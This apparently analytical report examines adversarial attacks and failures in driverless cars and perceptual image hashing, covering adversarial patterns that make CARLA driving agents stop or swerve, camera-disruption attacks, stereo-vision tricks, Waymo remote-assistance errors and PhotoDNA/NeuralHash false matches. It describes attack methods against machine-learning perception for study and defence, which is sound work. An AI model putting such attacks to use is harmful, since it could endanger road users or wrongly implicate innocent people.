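Uber's car detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash, ample time to stop at 44 mph. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started predicting its path from scratch. It treated an object with no history as stationary, and one labelled as a vehicle or a bicycle as travelling along its lane. None of these predictions showed her crossing the road. A wrong label would have mattered little if the software had kept her earlier positions, and Uber changed it to do so after the crash.

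The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its planning stage then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause was meant to give the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the car did not warn her when it began. Until about a second before the crash, she had been looking down towards a phone on which she was streaming a television show.

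### Three driving agents and two aims

Most of the studies so far tested one car, real or simulated. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University compared three complete driving programs, or agents, that other teams had built for a public competition in CARLA, a free simulator of city driving. Because the experiment used existing agents, others can repeat it. The researchers left the agents' code unchanged for the main tests.

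The agents, Rails, NEAT and TCP, all drive by camera, but their models produce different outputs. The model in Rails produces steering, throttle and brake commands directly. The one in NEAT produces waypoints, which are the next few positions the car should pass through, and the one in TCP can produce both. A conventional controller then turns waypoints into commands, using the gap between where the car is heading and where it should head, the sum of past gaps, and how fast the gap is changing.

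NEAT and TCP also have a rule based on GPS. The route provides a series of target points, and if the waypoints lead too far from the next target, the agent ignores them and steers towards the target.

The researchers put a printed pattern into the simulated scene and tried to make the car stop for no reason or steer off course. They used a straight road and a right-hand bend in one simulated town, where all three agents drove faultlessly when there was no pattern.

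Stopping attacks worked on all three agents. Each car halted on the straight road and failed to complete its route. With TCP, the researchers also tried a pattern of random noise and a cruder version of their own pattern, and the car drove past both. Three repetitions gave the same results. Wong and colleagues conclude that stopping attacks often generalise across agents. They made a separate pattern for each agent, so this conclusion applies to the method, and the experiment does not show that one pattern on a road would stop every car.

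Changing the steering was much harder. The researchers tried to send the car left into oncoming traffic on the straight road and to make it carry on ahead at the bend. At first every attempt failed. When they looked inside NEAT and TCP, they found that the patterns had fooled the recognisers but the error had disappeared in later processing. On the straight road, for example, TCP's recogniser aimed left, but the car received no command to turn left.

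To find out what had stopped the error, the researchers switched off parts of the agents. TCP left its lane without its GPS rule. NEAT still took the bend correctly without its rule, probably because of its controller. The researchers then bypassed the recognisers and fed both agents a constant wrong direction. Both cars left their lanes, but only when the rules were off. NEAT's controller therefore seems able to keep a weak steering error from taking the car out of its lane, but not a strong and steady one. For TCP, the GPS rule alone prevents a steering attack at 30% or more of the locations in that town.

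The difference between the two aims makes sense because a planned route shows where the road goes. This gives the agent evidence against turning into the opposite lane but not against stopping, since there might always be something in the way.

The study has considerable limits. The three agents date from 2021 and 2022 and came from a pool covering 2019 to 2023. As far as the researchers know, nobody uses any of them in a real car. All three rely on cameras, while most of the newer agents in the pool also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The tests took place at two spots in one town.

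Wong and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had a full copy of the recogniser, which no carmaker would hand out, so false stops are probably harder to cause in practice than in the study. But they assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the controller or the GPS rule and could not interfere with the GPS signal. Someone who knew the rule might design around it, much as the 2023 redesign took account of braking distance. The steering result is encouraging, but it comes from attacks that were not designed to get past the controller or the GPS rule.

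### Whether more sensors solve the problem

The usual reply is that a serious driverless car relies on lidar and often radar as well as cameras, and an alteration printed on a flat surface does not change the distance a laser measures. If the camera misses a pedestrian but the lidar detects something person-sized 20 metres ahead, the mismatch is a sign that something is wrong.

That argument works well for pedestrians and parked lorries. It is weaker for signs, because lidar measures shape and position, which do little to distinguish one speed limit from another. A map is the useful second signal for signs.

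Much also depends on how the car combines its sensors. In early fusion, the software merges the raw or lightly processed data and one recogniser works on the mixture. In late fusion, each sensor has its own recogniser, and the software compares the results. It projects the lidar's box around an object onto the camera image and measures the overlap with the camera's box:

IoU = shared area ÷ total area covered by the two boxes.

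If the overlap score for two boxes exceeds a set limit, the system treats them as one object. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half score one third.

Early fusion can pick up evidence too faint for either sensor to detect anything alone, but it produces no separate detections to compare. Late fusion does, and it needs a rule for when they differ, which involves the same trade-off as combining any two signals. Requiring both sensors to agree lets an attacker hide a pedestrian by fooling either one, while accepting a detection from either sensor lets an attacker create a false obstacle just as easily.

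A third option is to rank the sensors. Uber's car had lidar, radar and eleven cameras, and according to the NTSB its software gave some sensors priority over others and favoured recent detections. The radar detected the woman first and estimated her speed. Four tenths of a second later the lidar detected an unknown object, and the software treated it as new, with no history or speed. No sensor failed that night, but the rule for combining their data lost the radar's speed estimate.

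Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driverless cars' perception, published from 2019 to 2025, to see how well researchers had tested the combined systems. In 41 of the studies, the attack altered the raw input to a sensor, and only seven studies examined systems that fuse several sensors. In some of those seven, interfering with one sensor disrupted the fused result. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. Sixteen recommended a multi-sensor defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack they studied.

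The review rejects the assumption that fusion is secure simply because it is redundant. That is fair, but seven studies are too few to establish how secure it is. Fooling two kinds of sensor at once takes more equipment and more precise timing than altering a picture. That difficulty partly explains why there are so few such studies, and an attacker would face it too.

One recent experiment bears directly on the question. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, disturbed only the cameras of two newer CARLA agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which also have lidar. They simulated blurred pictures, pictures distorted by electrical interference and pictures with objects that were not there. The competition's driving score is

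driving score = share of the route completed × penalties,

where each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and each red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but does both once scores 42 out of 100.

Under continuous heavy blur, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5, so a normally working lidar did not make up for the ruined camera image in either agent. Disturbing the images about twice a second was sometimes enough to cause collisions. The milder results are erratic, and Interfuser scored 100 in several runs under attack, compared with 74 without one. All the runs used a single route of about 1.1 kilometres. The drop under heavy blur is too large to be chance, but the smaller differences may well be.

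Adding a second sensor of the same kind helps less still. Many vehicles and robots judge distance with stereo cameras, a pair mounted side by side. An object appears in slightly different places in the two pictures, and the distance Z follows from the shift s between them:

Z = fB ÷ s,

where f is the focal length of the cameras and B the gap between them. The software has to find the same point in both pictures, and a repeated pattern offers several points that look alike. If it picks the wrong one and measures a shift of 15 pixels rather than 10, an object 30 metres away seems to be only 20 metres away.

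The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described this weakness in every kind of stereo system tested by a team led by Sara Rampazzi, including conventional software and AI models. In one test, the researchers projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the car behind calculated that part of it was close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The announcement gives no failure rates, but it says that ordinary objects such as a striped fence can cause the error without an attacker.

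As a defence, Rampazzi's team added a step to conventional software that recognises repeated patterns and keeps the system from choosing the wrong distance. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested both defences in simulation and on a real vehicle at a closed site. Because the defences address the cause of the error, they should also help against repeated patterns that nobody placed on purpose.

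### Detecting an altered picture

Another approach is to check the pictures before the car acts on them. *AD²* describes a detector of the same name that Sahu and colleagues built to do this. It compares the overlapping views from three cameras, and it compares each set of pictures with the previous set. A real lorry should appear in both views where they overlap, and it should not vanish from one moment to the next. The detector labels each set as normal or as one of the three kinds of disturbance.

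It made no mistakes on 4,450 simulated samples from a route that was not in its training data. The best competing method was right 98.1% of the time, with a model about twenty times as large.

The perfect score covers only three disturbances, however, and the detector had trained on all of them. Two comparison methods, which looked for anything unusual without training on the attacks, classified about 40% of the samples correctly. Labelling every picture normal would have done as well, since 40% of the samples were normal. These methods detected the blur but could not distinguish the other two disturbances from ordinary pictures, and the trained detector might miss a new kind of attack in the same way.

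The attackers in the test also did not know the detector existed. Earlier researchers have broken many detectors once they knew how they worked. Sahu and colleagues reply that evading their detector would take very precise acoustic or electromagnetic signals, which background noise would disrupt. That may be true of those two attacks, but their argument does not apply to a pattern painted on a wall.

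False alarms could be a problem even without an attacker. None of the 1,780 normal samples in the test set off the detector, but with a sample of that size, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17% (at the 95% confidence level). For a car that checks its camera images 20 times a second, or 72,000 times an hour, that rate would mean about 120 false alarms an hour. A much longer test could rule out a rate that high. Until somebody runs one, a carmaker has to decide what the car should do when the alarm goes off.

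### Why a car cannot simply stop when unsure

The obvious answer is to stop. Sahu and colleagues themselves suggest a safe halt or a switch to a backup controller. Suppose that p is the probability that a hazard is real, L the harm from driving into it and S the harm from a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice if

pL > (1 − p)S, that is, if p > S ÷ (S + L).

How likely it must be that a stop is needed before the car brakes depends on the road. On an empty street, a needless stop does very little harm. If that harm is a thousandth of the harm from failing to stop when necessary, the car should stop even when the probability that it needs to is just 0.1%. With a lorry close behind on a fast road, the ratio might be a tenth, and the car should then brake only if the probability exceeds about 9%. Both ratios are invented.

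Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, recalled the software of all 1,194 of its cars because they might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up fast from behind (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2024). The company listed eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related. It disagreed with the regulator's conclusion and argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. The recall did not involve altered inputs, but an attacker who can cause false stops can choose a place where somebody is likely to be following closely.

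Caution can also make a car drive worse when there is no attack, and a car that stops more readily is easier for an attacker to stop on purpose. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses under attack to a safety controller that restrains its driving. Without an attack, the same controller made the car drive slowly and stop unnecessarily, and the car ran out of time after 74% of the route.

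A stationary car can itself be a hazard or an obstruction. In November 2026, several driverless taxis in San Francisco could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A car stuck like this may need help from remote staff.

Pulling over avoids this problem only if the car understands its situation. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit the pedestrian. It then pulled to the right to get out of traffic and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, the Los Angeles Times reported in *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). Cruise explained in its recall notice that the software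 chose between pulling over and staying put according to what the car had hit, where and how hard. The car had not detected the pedestrian underneath it, so it pulled over when it should have stayed still.

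## The Austin school bus and the limits of remote human help

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, as Texas law requires, then drove past it after a Waymo agent wrongly told the car that the bus was not signalling. Nobody had altered an input, but the case is relevant because federal investigators have published the car's query, the agent's answer and what the car did next, which together show what human oversight of a driverless car consists of.

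### One question and one answer

The details come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that does not yet give a probable cause.

At about 7:55 a.m., the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has five lanes, no central divider and a 35 mph limit, and the weather was clear. The Waymo came from the opposite direction with nobody inside and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

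After stopping, the Waymo contacted remote assistance, the staff who answer questions from driverless cars, with the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, as did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash. The five besides the Waymo were ordinary passenger cars, presumably driven by people.

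The car behaved correctly until the answer arrived. It had stopped, and the question it sent raised the right possibility. It might well have stayed stopped if it had not sent the question or had not acted on the reply.

### A recall for a different fault

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses since September 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened its first investigation that October after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says the car came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off, and past the extended stop arm.

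Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that it rolled out widely in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that were already yielding to a school bus then calculated that they were in its way, and moved off to clear the road. The cars had recognised the bus, and the fault lay in a later stage of the software, as it did in Tempe.

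Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined because it believed the correction was enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

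The 12 January incident happened eight weeks after Waymo finished installing that correction. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the road over waiting for a bus with its signals on. That change would not have helped a car that had just accepted an answer that the signals were off. This is an inference from the two accounts, and the NTSB may reach a different conclusion.

The NTSB is also examining an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route, and it has added another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and Koopman notes that NHTSA has not responded satisfactorily to several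 earlier ones.

In November 2026, NHTSA returned to the recall and opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the correction (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The query will assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation. Austin's buses carry cameras to record violations, but Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching.

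A related fault has appeared since. At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### What the remote staff do

Much of the public information about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

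The companies described broadly similar services. A car that meets something unusual sends a request, and a person looks at the scene and answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a path. The car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes. Interiano (2026) adds in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it should still be able to do something safe, such as pull off the freeway. Tesla allows the most human control, letting its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

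Waymo's agents work as a pool, taking requests from cars rather than watching particular ones. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then takes a request from another car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of agents on duty at any time at about 70, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives more than four million miles a week. That is about 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent works, so this many agents could not supervise the fleet continuously.

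Waymo's letter to Markey also states that the car, not the agents, is responsible for preventing collisions. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a child near a school, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that an agent in Novi called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

### What the companies would not disclose

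Senator Edward J. Markey's office published its findings in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars request help from remote staff. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests would reveal little, because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before a person replies.

That is a fair objection to counting requests, but not to counting the answers that cars receive and use. Suppose one Waymo trip in 20 leads to such an answer, and agents get one answer in a thousand wrong. At 400,000 trips a week, that makes 20,000 answers, 20 of them wrong. If only one trip in 500 leads to an answer, there are 800 answers and, on average, less than one error a week. (Both frequencies and the error rate are invented.) Without the real figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether errors like the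 Austin reply are very rare or happen every week.

The companies were more open about delay. Average one-way times between car and staff ran from 100 milliseconds to at least 300:

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 on average, 500 at worst |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 (median) |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 (median) |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to staff, 80 from staff to car |
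| Zoox | 333 at worst |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst-case delay. Markey's staff treat the spread in delays as a safety problem, which it would be for remote driving. They cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about four metres, can make remote driving dangerous. They also acknowledge that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote advice. When a stationary car is waiting for a yes or a no, a quarter of a second hardly matters because a person needs several seconds to look and reply.

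It seems unlikely that a slow connection misled the Austin agent or that the agent lacked a US driving licence, the two possibilities Markey's staff raised. The bus stood there while several cars passed, so a slightly delayed picture would probably have shown the same signals. The agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo agents who hold only a foreign licence are those in the Philippines, about half the workforce.

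### Whether a car can reject bad advice

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's staff replied that the Austin car had followed such advice. Both statements can be true, because a car can check some kinds of advice much better than others.

Waymo gives the example of an agent suggesting a path that a cyclist is about to enter. The car's own sensors detect the cyclist, and the software can wait. In Austin, however, the advice concerned a fact about the scene that the car had been unable to determine itself, so it had little to check the answer against. The car may also have judged correctly that it could pass the bus without hitting anyone. A safeguard against collisions does not necessarily stop a car from breaking a law meant to protect a child who has not yet stepped into the road.

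Designers could make a car that has detected flashing lights wait until a second person confirms a "No" answer or until the bus moves. Either would delay the car, and a car that waits too long blocks traffic, which is why Waymo wrote the rule about priority vehicles.

### The case for the companies

Waymo's main argument is its safety record. The company says that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence that the service as a whole, including its remote staff, prevents serious harm. It is much weaker evidence of safety around school buses, because the figure would not include the Austin incidents, which caused no crash, or the minor injury in Santa Monica.

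Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). He also said its cars safely meet thousands of school buses a week, according to Education Week (2026). Koopman's rough calculation suggests instead that Waymo's cars commit violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. The human drivers on East Oltorf Street that morning did no better than the car, but settling the question would require knowing how many times Waymo's cars met a bus with its signals on and how often people pass such buses on the same streets.

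The companies also train and check their staff. Waymo's agents must pass a test for each type of request, and the company withdraws their certification at once if they make a mistake. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that the programme followed the industry's code of practice. The audit provides useful assurance about procedures, but it does not show the public how often the agents' answers are right. Even Markey (2026), in a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, called such staff "not inherently unsafe" and possibly an important backup.

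### A confident misreading and a wrong answer

Remote staff can help only after the car requests it. Because the car requests help when it finds a situation ambiguous, an altered sign that the recogniser misreads with high confidence might never reach a person, as with the image filter that sends only uncertain cases to reviewers. This is an inference from how the companies describe their services, and no investigator has reported such a case. Waymo says its cars also request help in some ambiguous situations "even if the ADS [the driving software] can confidently proceed", which should catch some errors, but the software still has to detect the ambiguity.

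This is a pity, because people can usually still read an altered sign. A remote agent who saw the camera picture would probably identify it correctly.

The Austin case shows that having the car ask a person for help is not enough either, because the person can be wrong. Better training or a second opinion would reduce wrong answers, but wouldn't help when a car never asks. Making cars ask more often would catch more misreadings, but a small staff would then have less time for each question and more chances to make a mistake.

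### A person in the seat

A safety driver watches the road continuously and can brake without waiting for a request, which addresses the first weakness. Koopman notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars while it worked on the school-bus problem, or used bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from the buses. As far as Koopman knows, it did neither.

Minneapolis has considered an ordinance that would require a safety monitor in each car, paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*). For a fleet of 3,000 cars, that could mean up to 3,000 people on duty, compared with Waymo's current 70, and it would remove much of the commercial reason for a driverless taxi. The monitors might also be inattentive. Uber's operator in Tempe was looking down at a phone, and research suggests that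 human overseers commonly have trouble staying attentive. Putting a temporary safety driver in cars on school routes during school hours would have cost far less and covered most of the known risk.

### Federal rules and bills

No federal standards governed remote assistance when Markey's staff reported in March 2026. Markey announced a bill to set requirements for where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need, how long the connection may take and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026)). The reporting requirement looks the most valuable, particularly if it covers wrong answers as well as the number of requests.

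Other proposals address only part of the subject. The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote assistants for driverless commercial vehicles to work in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). A similar rule for taxis would not have prevented the Austin error, because the agent who made it was in Michigan. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin deals with driverless cars that get in the way of emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026)). The broader SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would strengthen safety requirements and make crash data more transparent, according to the Office of Congressman Bob Latta's *Latta Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), but crash data alone would not have included what happened on East Oltorf Street.

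## Matching uploaded images against lists of illegal material

Many online services compare the pictures people upload or send with lists of known child sexual abuse images. A person whose picture matches can lose their account and be reported to the authorities, so a false match can badly hurt an innocent person. The frequency of false matches is hard to establish because the published error rates measure different things.

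### File hashes and perceptual hashes

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. With an ordinary file hash such as MD5, changing anything in the file changes the whole code, so two different files are extremely unlikely to have the same code by accident. However, a copy of an image saved at a different size no longer matches the original.

A perceptual hash gives similar-looking pictures the same or similar codes, so a service can recognise a resized copy of a listed picture. This also makes false alarms more likely, because two unrelated pictures can look similar enough to match.

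Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a widely used perceptual hash, in 2009. It is a fixed formula that nobody trained on examples. As Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, describes it, the program shrinks a grey copy of the picture and measures how the brightness changes across it. The result is 144 numbers between 0 and 255. To compare two codes a and b, a service can compute the distance

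d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₄₄ − b₁₄₄)²]

and report a match if d is below a threshold. If every one of the 144 numbers differs by 12, for example, the distance is 144. Microsoft has not published its threshold, but Steinebach considers a value between 150 and 175 a good compromise between false alarms and missed copies.

Apple's NeuralHash does the same job with a neural network whose output becomes a code of 96 binary digits. Both hashes are meant to find copies of pictures already on a list. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects companies' reports of such images, has shared more than nine million hashes with companies and partner organisations, according to Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (2026).

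### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced that its devices would check photos bound for iCloud storage against a list of known abuse images. Encryption would keep Apple from viewing the matching photos until an account had enough of them, a threshold the company expected to set at 30 (MacRumors, *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document*, 2021). Apple's staff would then look at the photos, and if they confirmed the matches, Apple would notify the authorities (ITPro, *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*).

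Apple chose its threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains the reasoning. Apple measured about 3 false matches per 100 million photos in tests, but to be cautious it assumed one per million and a photo library larger than any customer's.

If a library holds n photos and each has a chance p of a false match, the expected number of false matches is λ = np. When λ is well below 30, the chance of reaching 30 is roughly

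e^(−λ) × λ³⁰ ÷ 30!

At Apple's cautious rate, a library of 10,000 photos has an expected 0.01 false matches (λ = 0.01). If one match were enough to flag an account, about 1% of such libraries would be flagged wrongly. With 30 matches required, the chance is practically zero, and it reaches one in a trillion only for a library of about 5.8 million photos. However, the higher threshold would also miss accounts with only a few real matches.

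The formula assumes that false matches are independent, which may not hold for someone whose library is mostly similar photos of the same child. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* similarly objected that Apple had not described the roughly 100 million photos in its test, beyond saying that about 500,000 were pornographic, and that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of pictures alike.

Most public criticism concerned surveillance. Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that governments would use the system to search for other material. A promise of human review does not address that fear, because the danger is in what somebody adds to the list. Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022, but NeuralHash is still on its devices and the company has not said what it is for.

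### Accidental matches among celebrity photos

Outsiders could not check Apple's error rate against the real list because possessing the images on it is a crime almost everywhere. Two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium instead looked for accidental matches in a public collection of celebrity portraits and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel computed hashes for 202,599 photos of faces and compared every pair, about 20.5 billion in all. For NeuralHash, they counted a match only when two hashes were identical. For PhotoDNA, they counted a match when the distance between two hashes was within a threshold, and they reported results for thresholds of 150 and 175. They considered a match false if the two photos looked different to a person. When they could not decide, they did not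 count the match as false.

| Hash and rule for a match | False pairs found | Share of photos in a false pair |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical codes | 12 | 1 in 8,400 |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 1 | 1 in 101,000 |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 32 | 1 in 3,200 |

The stricter PhotoDNA threshold produced fewer false alarms but missed about 24% of the near-identical pictures in the collection, compared with 18% at the looser threshold.

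In an equally large collection of pictures without people, neither hash produced a false match. So Open Privacy's suspicion in 2021 was right, at least for faces. An ideal 96-digit code should produce its first accidental match after about 280 trillion pictures, but NeuralHash produced one after only about 70,000 portraits. Portraits share a layout, with a face in the middle and hair around it, and many of the 96 digits tend to come out the same. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculate that NeuralHash was no better for these photos than an ideal code of about 31 digits.

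Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions. The researchers were still in discussions with Microsoft, and they say their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

Steinebach had found no false matches at either threshold, but he made far fewer comparisons. In his larger test, he compared 600 pictures with a collection of 160,000, or about 96 million pairs. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one false match in about 640 million pairs at the looser threshold, and at that rate he would most likely have found none. He warned that real services check far more pictures against longer lists, and might need a stricter threshold.

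The new study also has limits. Its photos are mostly frontal portraits of celebrities, more than 70% of them white, whereas real abuse images vary much more. The researchers asked organisations that hold such images to help with a direct test, but had received no positive reply when they submitted the paper.

All these matches were accidental. Researchers have also reported that people can deliberately alter pictures to cause both false matches and missed ones.

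### Any pair, or one upload against a list

In a group of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is about 51%, but the chance that somebody shares yours is 6%, because you belong to only 22 of the group's 253 pairs.

The same applies to hashes. Let r be the chance that two unrelated pictures match. In a collection of N pictures, the chance of at least one false match somewhere is

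1 − (1 − r)^(N(N−1)/2),

while the chance that one upload falsely matches something on a list of L pictures is

1 − (1 − r)^L.

If PhotoDNA at the stricter threshold falsely matches one in 20.5 billion pairs of different pictures, a collection of 200,000 pictures has a 62% chance of containing at least one false match. For one upload checked against a list of 200,000, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. The single-upload figure is the relevant one for a user worried about a false accusation, but headlines about "collisions" usually give the figure for a whole collection.

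| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| First false NeuralHash match after about 70,000 photos | Any pair in a collection |
| 1, 12 or 32 false pairs | Any pair in a collection |
| 1 in 101,000 (PhotoDNA, threshold 150) | One photo against about 200,000 others |
| 3 in 100 million (Apple's test) | One photo against a list |
| 1 in 50 billion (PhotoDNA) | One image, with no list length given |
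| 1 in a trillion (Apple's target) | One account in a year |

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives PhotoDNA's estimated rate of false alarms as 1 in 50 billion, citing Farid's 2019 testimony to the US Congress. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that Farid did not explain in that testimony how anyone arrived at the figure. They also quote the requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, which included a limit of one misclassified image in 50 billion. The figure may have begun as a design goal that people later quoted as a measurement.

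Whether the new results contradict the 2008 claim of one error per 50 billion depends on whether it counts comparisons between two pictures or images checked against a whole list. If it counts comparisons, the 20.5 billion made in the new work had about a one in three chance of producing at least one false match. Finding one at the stricter threshold would then be unremarkable, though 32 at the looser threshold would be far too many. But the 2008 wording refers to images. If it counts those, the claimed rate is about 500,000 times lower than the 1 in 101,000 found for portraits.

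Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compare "1 in 50 billion" with error rates of between 0.1% and more than 10%, some of which are projections for collections of up to 100 million pictures. These rates are correct for one portrait compared with 100 million others, but a service compares each upload with its list, not with other uploads. Scanning more uploads produces more false alarms in total, but the chance that any single upload causes one rises only if the list gets longer. NCMEC's list has about nine million entries.

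List length also determines how well Apple's requirement of 30 matches would have worked. In the researchers' projections for NeuralHash, a portrait has a 0.06% chance of a false match against a million other portraits and a 0.55% chance against ten million. A library of 10,000 portraits would have about six false matches with the shorter list, and the chance of reaching 30 would be under three in a trillion. With the longer list it would have about 55, and Apple would almost certainly have flagged the account, leaving human review as the only protection.

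That is a worst case, and Apple's own test suggests that false matches are much rarer among ordinary photos. Apple reported three in 100 million test photos. If just 1% of those photos had produced false matches at the same rate as the celebrity portraits, a list of only 200,000 entries would have produced about 120.

### An illustration of daily false alarms

Microsoft reported that it scanned more than 9.6 billion pictures and videos in 2024 on the messaging and email services covered by an EU regulation, or about 26 million a day. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that such a service had the error rate Apple measured for NeuralHash, 3 in 100 million:

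26 million uploads a day × 0.00000003 ≈ 0.8 false alarms a day.

That is about 290 false alarms a year. Microsoft identified over 26,000 items as abuse material that year, so if those were all the real matches, about 1% of alarms would be false. At one error per million items, there would be 26 false alarms a day, and more than a quarter of all alarms would be false. At one error per 50 billion, there would be one false alarm every five years. Because only about one item in 370,000 is a real match, false alarms can make up a noticeable share of the review queue even when the error rate sounds negligible.

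The false-match rate for celebrity portraits is not a sensible figure to use in this calculation. With a list of nine million images, PhotoDNA's rate at the stricter threshold would produce more than 11,000 false alarms a day, while Microsoft identified about 70 items a day. Its reviewers could have rejected thousands of false matches every day without the company mentioning it, but it seems much more likely that most uploads and most listed images do not resemble celebrity portraits.

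### The reply from child-protection bodies

Child-protection organisations answer such criticism mainly from experience. In 2023 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*, a reply to an open letter from academics who opposed mandatory scanning. The centre had used these tools for more than ten years and was detecting and removing tens of thousands of images a day with perceptual hashes. People had also objected that PhotoDNA would make errors, it wrote, but "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". It also argued that critics never specify how many errors would be acceptable, and that society keeps radar guns and airport scanners despite their mistakes because it has procedures for dealing with them.

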